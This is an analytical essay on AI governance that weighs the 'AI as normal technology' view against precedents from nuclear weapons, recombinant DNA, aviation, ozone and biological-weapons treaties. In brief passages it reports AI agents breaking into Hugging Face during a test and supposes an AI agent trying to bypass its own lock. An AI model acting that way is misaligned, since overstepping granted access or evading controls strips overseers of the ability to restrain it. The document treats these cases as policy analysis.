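Companies also need a business reason to adopt controls. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. On social media, by contrast, people could rarely trace a particular harm to a company's algorithm, so the company's reputation suffered less, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so how often companies have a strong incentive to adopt controls will depend largely on how many uses fall into each group.

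### Resilience or restriction

This picture leads Narayanan and Kapoor to mostly oppose what they call nonproliferation, in which governments try to limit who holds powerful AI through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. For AI, this includes stronger cyber defences, early warning systems, more technical experts in government and a healthy free press.

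They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds of one, so published probabilities are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Governments could instead fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and protect whistleblowers, all of which would be useful however AI turned out.

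They warn that restriction would concentrate power. If only a few companies could build advanced models, thousands of products would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. Computer worms similarly spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would lose the access they need to study safety. Governments would also gain authority over what people may build and publish, and might have to keep extending it as training became cheaper.

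The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the same two authors, develops this warning. The paper counts an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking, and argues that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. It gives the example of the US government, which once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that the original essay's argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

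Open-weight models are the hardest case for this policy. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that promoting them would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously while staying ready to change course. But once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall every copy, so promoting open-weight models is one of the few policies that cannot easily be reversed.

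### Slow change and sudden harm

AI may be unlike earlier technologies even if it is spreading gradually. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he concludes that AI is not a normal technology, because it develops abilities and risks that even its makers do not anticipate.

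Electric motors took 40 years to transform factories, and people still made every decision about what to produce afterward. A bank or a ministry could hand its decisions to AI just as slowly and still end up with staff who can no longer judge those decisions or resume making them. Factory owners never faced that outcome, and a slow transition would not make it more familiar, though it would give people more time to notice it.

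Narayanan argues that people should refuse to let AI own and run companies. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, he said that a world in which it did so would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned. Preventing this is a political aim, however, and the history of electricity gives no assurance that societies will achieve it. The original essay also makes no prediction about what would follow the world it describes, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers, so it leaves open a later break with the past.

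Slow adoption also offers little protection against people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers.

Unreliability is less of an obstacle to attackers than to businesses. In his keynote, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of leading AI agents had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes getting the same result each time, coping with small changes and failing without lasting damage. If an agent scores 70 per cent because it always succeeds at seven tasks in ten, an employer can give it those seven. But an agent that fails at random 30 per cent of the time on every task is of little use for running a payroll. An intruder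 whose agent had only a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt would still have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success in 30 attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>), if the attempts were independent and nobody reacted to the failures.

Defenders can use the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software has for years found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download it, they note, defenders gained the most because they had better access to their own systems and could repair what they found. But a repair protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, which may mean testing old equipment, finding money and interrupting work. Kapoor and Narayanan document the same kinds of delay in the rest of the economy, so their evidence on adoption is also a reason to doubt that resilience will arrive in time.

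Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect resilience to develop by itself. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and they describe the American government as poor at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. They object to relying on restriction instead, on the grounds that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. If they are right on both points, neither resilience nor restriction is enough alone. A few months' delay would be valuable if defenders used it to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time.

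Harm can also begin before a product reaches customers, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The incident is hard to reconcile with their restated thesis that AI's risks arise in deployment, not development. They could reply that giving an agent a route to the internet is a form of deployment, and that the remedy is least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task requires.

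### Adoption and output in 2026

Economic data from 2026 mostly fit the prediction of slow change. In US Census Bureau surveys that repeated the same question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50 per cent in a little under five years, or in under three if it kept growing by the same proportion. Either would be quick compared with electrification, but a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work.

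McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. That share could stay the same even if AI's economic effect were growing. The effect on profit could have grown at companies that already reported one, and competition may have forced companies to pass their savings on to customers, in which case AI would be making the economy more productive without raising profits.

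Programmers took up AI early, so their work is a good place to see where the gains go. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Narayanan's explanation is that writing code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. Programmers also have to decide what to build, then test it, integrate it and take responsibility for it.

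A rough calculation supports him. If coding takes a third of the time on a project and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.27,

a gain of 27 per cent. Even instantaneous coding would raise output by only half. The match with the measured 30 per cent may be partly luck, since 180 per cent is the top of a range and more activity need not mean faster work. The limit would also rise if AI took over some of the deciding and testing.

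These figures have little bearing on the dispute about danger. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson cites average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent in support of their view of the labour market, but still thinks AI is abnormal.

### What would change minds

Record scores on AI tests are consistent with both views, so better evidence would come from AI's use and its effects. A jump in productivity across many industries, including heavily regulated ones, within a year or two of a new model would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect that organisations will have to restructure first. So would a finding that in forecasting or medicine, as in chess, people working with AI add nothing to what it can do alone. On safety, the strongest evidence against them would be a system that defeated controls a competent operator had set up properly, whereas a breach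 caused by careless controls would fit their account.

People who expect a break with the past should become less confident if models match experts for another decade while economic growth and scientific progress continue at their old pace. They should also become less confident if each dangerous new ability causes brief trouble and then mainly helps defenders. Slow growth over a year or two should lower their confidence less, because signs of a coming catastrophic attack or loss of control would not appear in economic statistics.

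Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself. They have since begun to look for evidence on whether it can. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, their list of their own essays, reports two case studies and concludes that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The agents worked on problems that human researchers had studied but whose results were still unpublished, so the agents could not copy the answers and the researchers could judge the agents' work. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail.

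In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But they also write that adapting to advanced AI "will require dramatic institutional change", and that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. The original essay had argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. The two positions are compatible only if ordinary lawmaking, which can change institutions a great deal, is quick enough.

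## What does the comparison with nuclear weapons show?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which societies absorbed without rebuilding the international order. People who doubt that AI will be absorbed as easily often compare it with nuclear weapons. The danger of nuclear weapons was clear after August 1945, yet governments took almost 23 years to agree on a treaty to stop them spreading.

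### Secrecy and early warnings

German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, realised that it might make a bomb possible and urged other physicists to keep their results secret. A group in Paris published anyway. Szilárd then persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, in a letter dated 2 August 1939, that Germany might be working on such a weapon. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard, the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons*, the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

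Szilárd has a reputation for foreseeing a dangerous technology and making it safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a case study by Katja Grace to check whether he deserves it (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Grace's conclusion that Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work.

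The philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI developer cannot count on a long lead over its rivals, because Soviet spies got key ideas out of even Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main weapons laboratory. He therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until just before someone builds a powerful system.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought openness would be safer. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating over its control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Bohr gave no details about inspection or what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

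Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many American officials preferred to believe that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than five years after the warning, and surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

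### The plan for an international monopoly

After Hiroshima, ideas that would have sounded naive a year earlier became official policy. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to decide what the United States should propose. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, led the consultants who wrote the plan.

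The consultants first tried to design a system of inspections. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that they gave this up as the main safeguard because it could not provide security while nations still ran their own nuclear industries. The same plant can supply a power station or a bomb, and an inspector cannot see what its owner intends.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still operate less dangerous reactors under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's motives, because any mine or bomb-capable plant outside the Authority's control would itself be a warning sign. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

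The consultants knew that the line between safe and dangerous work could move. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore gave the Authority the job of redrawing it, along with the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives. The consultants also conceded that their plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they thought inevitable.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch changed it to leave most mining and refining to private industry, and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. Five days later Andrei Gromyko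 presented a Soviet counterproposal.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Private industry does most of the mining, and the Authority surveys and supervises | Outside the agreement |
| American bombs | The Authority takes them over in stages | The United States gives them up once controls and punishments are working | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
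| Violations | Early warning gives other countries time to respond | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

The Commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

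### Why the plan failed

Some historians and analysts blame the plan's terms for the Soviet rejection. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The order of the steps supports this reading, since the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and its secrets about its scientific progress, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

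Others blame Baruch, especially his campaign against the veto. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the no-veto clause "unrealistic". Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without anyone's permission. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch's vanity made matters worse, since he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan.

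Documents from Stalin's files make it doubtful that better terms or a better envoy would have helped. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were attacking its absence, and Stalin agreed. But Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean either man wanted an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

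Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The cause most likely to recur with other technologies is a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned which Soviet sites to bomb. The Soviet leadership regarded foreign inspectors as a threat in any case, and many American officials thought they could not defend Western Europe without nuclear weapons.

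Soviet sources are still limited, and Gromyko was speaking long after the event. But Stalin gave his order ten months before Baruch's speech, so a fairer draft would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two powers of roughly equal strength or a different leader in Moscow. For AI, this suggests that a well-designed agreement may have to wait until the main rivals want one.

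### An agency and a treaty

Governments eventually settled for much less. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it opened in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects power plants and research reactors to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. It does not own the world's uranium, and it cannot stop a nuclear power from building more bombs.

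The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich explains in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to make nuclear technology look legitimate, turn public attention from its military uses and shape the postwar order. She adds that governments adopted the controls states would agree to, even when more foolproof ones were available.

The inspections have nevertheless worked fairly well. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, call them extraordinarily successful, apart from the agency's failure in Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit the agency with helping to change the behaviour of most countries it caught breaking the rules, though not North Korea's. They also counted Iran as a success so far. Two years later, however, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites because they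 were unwilling to rely on inspection there.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons for the time being. Those five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members agreed not to acquire the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this unequal bargain became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

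In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it.

The agency and the treaty both came too late to prevent an arms race. The superpowers' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, doubling about every 16 months. The treaty has been much better at limiting the number of countries with bombs than the size of their arsenals. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, warned that the number of nuclear weapons in the world was rising again for the first time since the Cold War.

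### What researchers have taken from this history

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 English-language studies that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checked the reference lists of the studies she found for more. She sorted the studies by the problem they addressed: how to govern a transformative technology in its early years, how rival states should manage the danger, which international institutions and agreements to build, and how to regulate safety at home.

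Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. One use is to supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races, in which the first to finish gets most of the reward. In their model, investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Other researchers have adapted nuclear deterrence to AI, suggesting that rivals could deter each other by threatening sabotage.

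The history also provides warnings. The Baruch Plan is a reason to expect that rivals will see an AI agreement as unfair if it preserves one country's lead. A nuclear policy that worked can also be a warning, if its success depended on something AI lacks. Hatz's example is the proposal for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Many of the studies discuss this proposal, and most of those that do criticise it. Several studies conclude that controls on advanced chips would be easier to enforce than direct monitoring of what AI systems can do.

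Finally, Hatz argues that the nuclear precedent widens the range of options people will consider. Once a government has seriously offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body, similarly ambitious ideas about AI are harder to dismiss. But violent ideas also became respectable in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, and how even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a prominent pacifist, called on the United States to threaten the Soviets with war.

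The studies of domestic regulation are the most optimistic, and they draw more on nuclear power stations than on weapons. One recommends requiring AI developers to show that certain risks are below a threshold set in advance, as nuclear plant operators must.

The review can't show how often the comparison misleads people. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and those that made no explicit recommendations. Most of the 43 studies therefore come from researchers who already expected the history to be useful. She also didn't test whether officials who think about AI in nuclear terms make better decisions.

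### How far the technologies resemble each other

Governments funded and controlled nearly all early nuclear work, whereas companies lead the development of AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A treaty between states would therefore apply to most AI developers only through national law. The difference from nuclear weapons is smaller for the most advanced models. Few companies can afford the computing power to build them, and more than two-thirds of the world's supply of that computing power is in the United States and China.

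Nuclear weapons are also easier to detect than AI models. Afina and Lewis point out that bomb material has a measurable signature, so inspectors can detect even tiny traces, while someone could copy a trained AI model without its owner noticing. Baruch worried that the world might have only 12 months' warning after a country seized a plant, but a thief with enough computers could run a stolen model the same day.

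Governments had to create some of this visibility, though. In the late 1940s, many American officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Chips are physical objects too, and governments could learn to track them better, although chips give off no radiation and far outnumber reactors.

AI has many more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), so strict controls on nuclear technology did not affect most of the economy. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while an AI model that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

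They overstate how clear the line is between peaceful and military nuclear technology. They say extracting plutonium from spent fuel has no peaceful purpose, but France does it on an industrial scale to make fuel for power stations. Röhrlich writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where the line lies, and that governments drew it through years of negotiation. Governments might be able to draw one for AI too, but it would probably have to separate uses of the same model, which are harder to inspect than different kinds of nuclear plant.

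Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave the world a shared understanding of what nuclear weapons do. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and experts still disagree about whether it could. But Röhrlich argues that the shock of the bombings did not simply convince leaders to stop the weapons from spreading. Several thought that nobody could stop the spread, and the bombings led the Soviet Union to speed up its own project and Britain to restart one. Even if a disaster settles whether a technology is dangerous, it may not settle how to respond, and some governments may decide that they need the technology themselves.

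The competition may also have no natural end. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and still retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful. This matters if the Non-Proliferation Treaty is taken as a precedent, because the superpowers accepted limits on who else could have the bomb after reaching something like a stalemate, which two countries racing to build better AI might never reach.

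The deepest difference is that a nuclear weapon, unlike an AI agent, does nothing by itself. Klyman and Piliero want an AI counterpart to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They note that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks. An AI agent might try to bypass its lock, so a lock for AI would have to withstand the system inside as well as intruders.

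### The dispute over the analogy

Critics of the comparison object to what it leads governments to do. Writing for the policy institute Chatham House in June 2023, Afina and Lewis argued that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They said fear of such a risk was distracting people from harms AI was already causing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They proposed instead that governments regulate AI products much as they regulate medicines, and that an international panel gather evidence, as one does on climate change.

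Klyman and Piliero, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argue that states can restrict conduct even when they cannot contain a technology. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept their warships but agreed not to manoeuvre them dangerously close to each other. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents or the start of a large training run.

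The commentary in AI Frontiers makes a more economic argument, describing the nuclear regime as an export cartel that works only while its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition, but advanced chips meet it only partly. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. On this view, the comparison leads people to expect more control than governments can deliver.

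Hatz replies that such criticism overlooks the purpose of the comparison. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is useful. Klyman and Piliero partly support her view, since they reject the nuclear model but still recommend coded locks and the kind of dialogue Washington had with Moscow.

Hatz and the critics disagree less than they seem to. Both doubt that governments should copy the IAEA, and the critics have stronger evidence for that doubt. However, Hatz's reply does not answer their complaint that the comparison distracts officials or raises false hopes. To test that complaint, researchers would have to study how officials use the comparison.

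### A precedent for magnitude

The nuclear comparison weakens the claim that advanced AI would be the first power of its size. Since the 1950s a few leaders have been able to kill tens of millions of people within hours, and Baruch had already told delegates in 1946 that no adequate defence existed. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though governments rejected the controls that the planners of 1946 considered essential. This is some evidence that partial measures can be enough, but it is a single case that might have gone differently.

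Nuclear weapons are a much poorer precedent for the kind of power advanced AI would be. The treaty and the agency govern people and states, mostly by controlling a material, and neither had to deal with a material that could act on its own. The 1946 plan also relied on a regulator that knew more than anyone it regulated. Baruch wanted the Authority to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. It could have achieved that by hiring the best physicists. An agency could not hire people who understood more than a superhuman AI system, so it would have to rely on other AI systems to explain what that system was doing, and it might have no independent way to check their explanations.

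## What do biotechnology, aviation and other precedents show?

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check that countries have destroyed their stockpiles. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, doesn't regard AI as an ordinary technology. In a statement from The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired, she called the present a turning point comparable to the start of the nuclear age.

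Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, attributes the world's survival so far to luck, and doubts that the luck would last with an AI beyond human control. The nuclear record gives him some support. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, a combined rate of about two every three years. When the worst outcome has never happened, it is hard to tell whether good governance or luck prevented it. Technologies that fail more often, but with less damage, provide better evidence of which rules work.

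### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, a scientific meeting in June 1973 led to a public letter of warning, and Berg then chaired a committee that called for an official advisory body, an international conference and a pause in the most dangerous experiments.

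The pause was narrow, covering work with animal tumour viruses and experiments that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to TIME's *DOOMSDAY*. Many scientists protested when Berg's committee published its appeal in July 1974, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Leo Szilárd had failed to get the same unanimity from physicists in 1939. He asked for indefinite secrecy on the eve of a war, whereas Berg asked for a few months' delay in experiments that only a small number of laboratories could do.

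About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, so that the riskiest work would need the most secure laboratories. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on careful technicians. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led to guidelines in 1976 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

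The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, while companies followed them voluntarily. Few companies existed yet, so restraint meant giving up far less than it would have a decade later. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but Genentech, the first big firm in the field, was not founded until 1976.

*Reconsidering Asilomar*, published in The Scientist 25 years after the events, calls the response "remarkably swift". The response was swift, but the feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can agree to be careful, but it is much weaker evidence that their precautions would have contained something truly dangerous. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference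 dealt with accidents among people trying to avoid them.

### Civil aviation

In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty that still governs international flight. An aircraft that flies abroad needs a certificate of airworthiness from its country of registration, and other countries must accept that certificate if the standards behind it meet an international minimum. Countries have a strong reason to meet that minimum, because their airlines could otherwise lose access to foreign airports. Aviation regulators have also had plenty of real failures to learn from.

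The convention also requires an inquiry into serious accidents involving foreign aircraft, and rules added in 1951 make prevention the sole purpose of an investigation, leaving blame to the courts. The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what such an inquiry can achieve. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. Investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean, then put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, simulating thousands of flights, until the metal split. The cause was metal fatigue, and every manufacturer could use that finding. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

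Even this system can fall behind the companies it oversees. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the American regulator's behalf, and key officials did not know how powerful the software had become. Most of the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, early enough to save many other people. Grounding worked because each aircraft stayed where its owner parked it.

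Certification before use is harder to transfer to AI than accident investigation is. Engineers can state the speeds, loads and temperatures an airliner must withstand, and test the aircraft beyond those limits. The uses of a general AI model are too open-ended for anyone to write a comparable list.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and world production recovered. In 1985 British researchers reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

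Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The first version required only that wealthy countries halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But members could tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty, and by 1992 they had agreed to stop nearly all production in wealthy countries by 1996. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries an economic reason to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

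International limits on CFCs worked in large part because of the market. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, when it saw a potential business in selling replacements. Cheating could also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists monitoring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

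### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than Montreal, at least on paper. Governments had banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, and now they also banned developing or possessing them, but they did not create an inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused country might hold a veto.

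The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the treaty's official texts, secretly expanded its weapons programme around the time the treaty took effect, partly through a network of institutes that posed as civilian drug research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western experts found the story plausible. A senior scientist defected in 1989 with details of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth about Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

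Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats, since a tank that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and would expose the secrets of honest companies. Inspections of AI developers would face both problems.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 included inspections. By 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü once led, had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria still used the nerve agent sarin after joining, so inspections don't guarantee compliance, but they gave other governments evidence of a kind they lacked about Sverdlovsk at the time. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Robinson and Üzümcü both signed, asks for an international agreement on limits that are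 "clear and verifiable". The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for verifying compliance.

### From warning to rule

| Danger | First credible warning | Binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, biologists' letter | 1976, US guidelines for funded laboratories | 3 |
| Aircraft accidents | 1908, first death in an aeroplane crash | 1919, Paris Convention, forerunner of Chicago | 11 |
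| Ozone loss | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1939, Einstein's letter | 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29 |
| Biological weapons | 1925, ban on use in war | 1972, ban on possession | 47 |
| Advanced AI | 2023, OpenAI founders' call for inspections | No worldwide rule by early December 2026 | 3 so far |

The starting dates are matters of judgement. Counting from Hiroshima would cut the nuclear delay to 23 years, and counting from I. J. Good's 1965 paper would give AI the longest delay in the table. The rules also differ in reach. The 1976 guidelines applied in one country. If rules with such limited reach count, AI already has a binding rule, because the European Union has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2025.

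A rule adopted quickly may still fail, and long delays do not always cause serious harm. A thirteen-year delay was tolerable for ozone because the damage built up slowly, but the delay in controlling nuclear weapons left time for an arms race.

Governments can act faster when they want to. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites the International Energy Agency, which governments set up in 1974, about a year after the Arab oil embargo began. But it also describes how a 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled once the United States withdrew. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework on AI risks by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. If governments met that deadline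 with binding rules, they would have acted faster than they did on any treaty in the table.

### Which of the helpful conditions hold for AI?

Ozone was the most favourable of the four cases. Few companies made CFCs, the damage became visible, substitutes were being developed, and governments had time to tighten weak rules. Aviation had many manufacturers and no substitute, but its failures were obvious and small enough to survive. The Biological Weapons Convention suffered most from failures that a government could hide.

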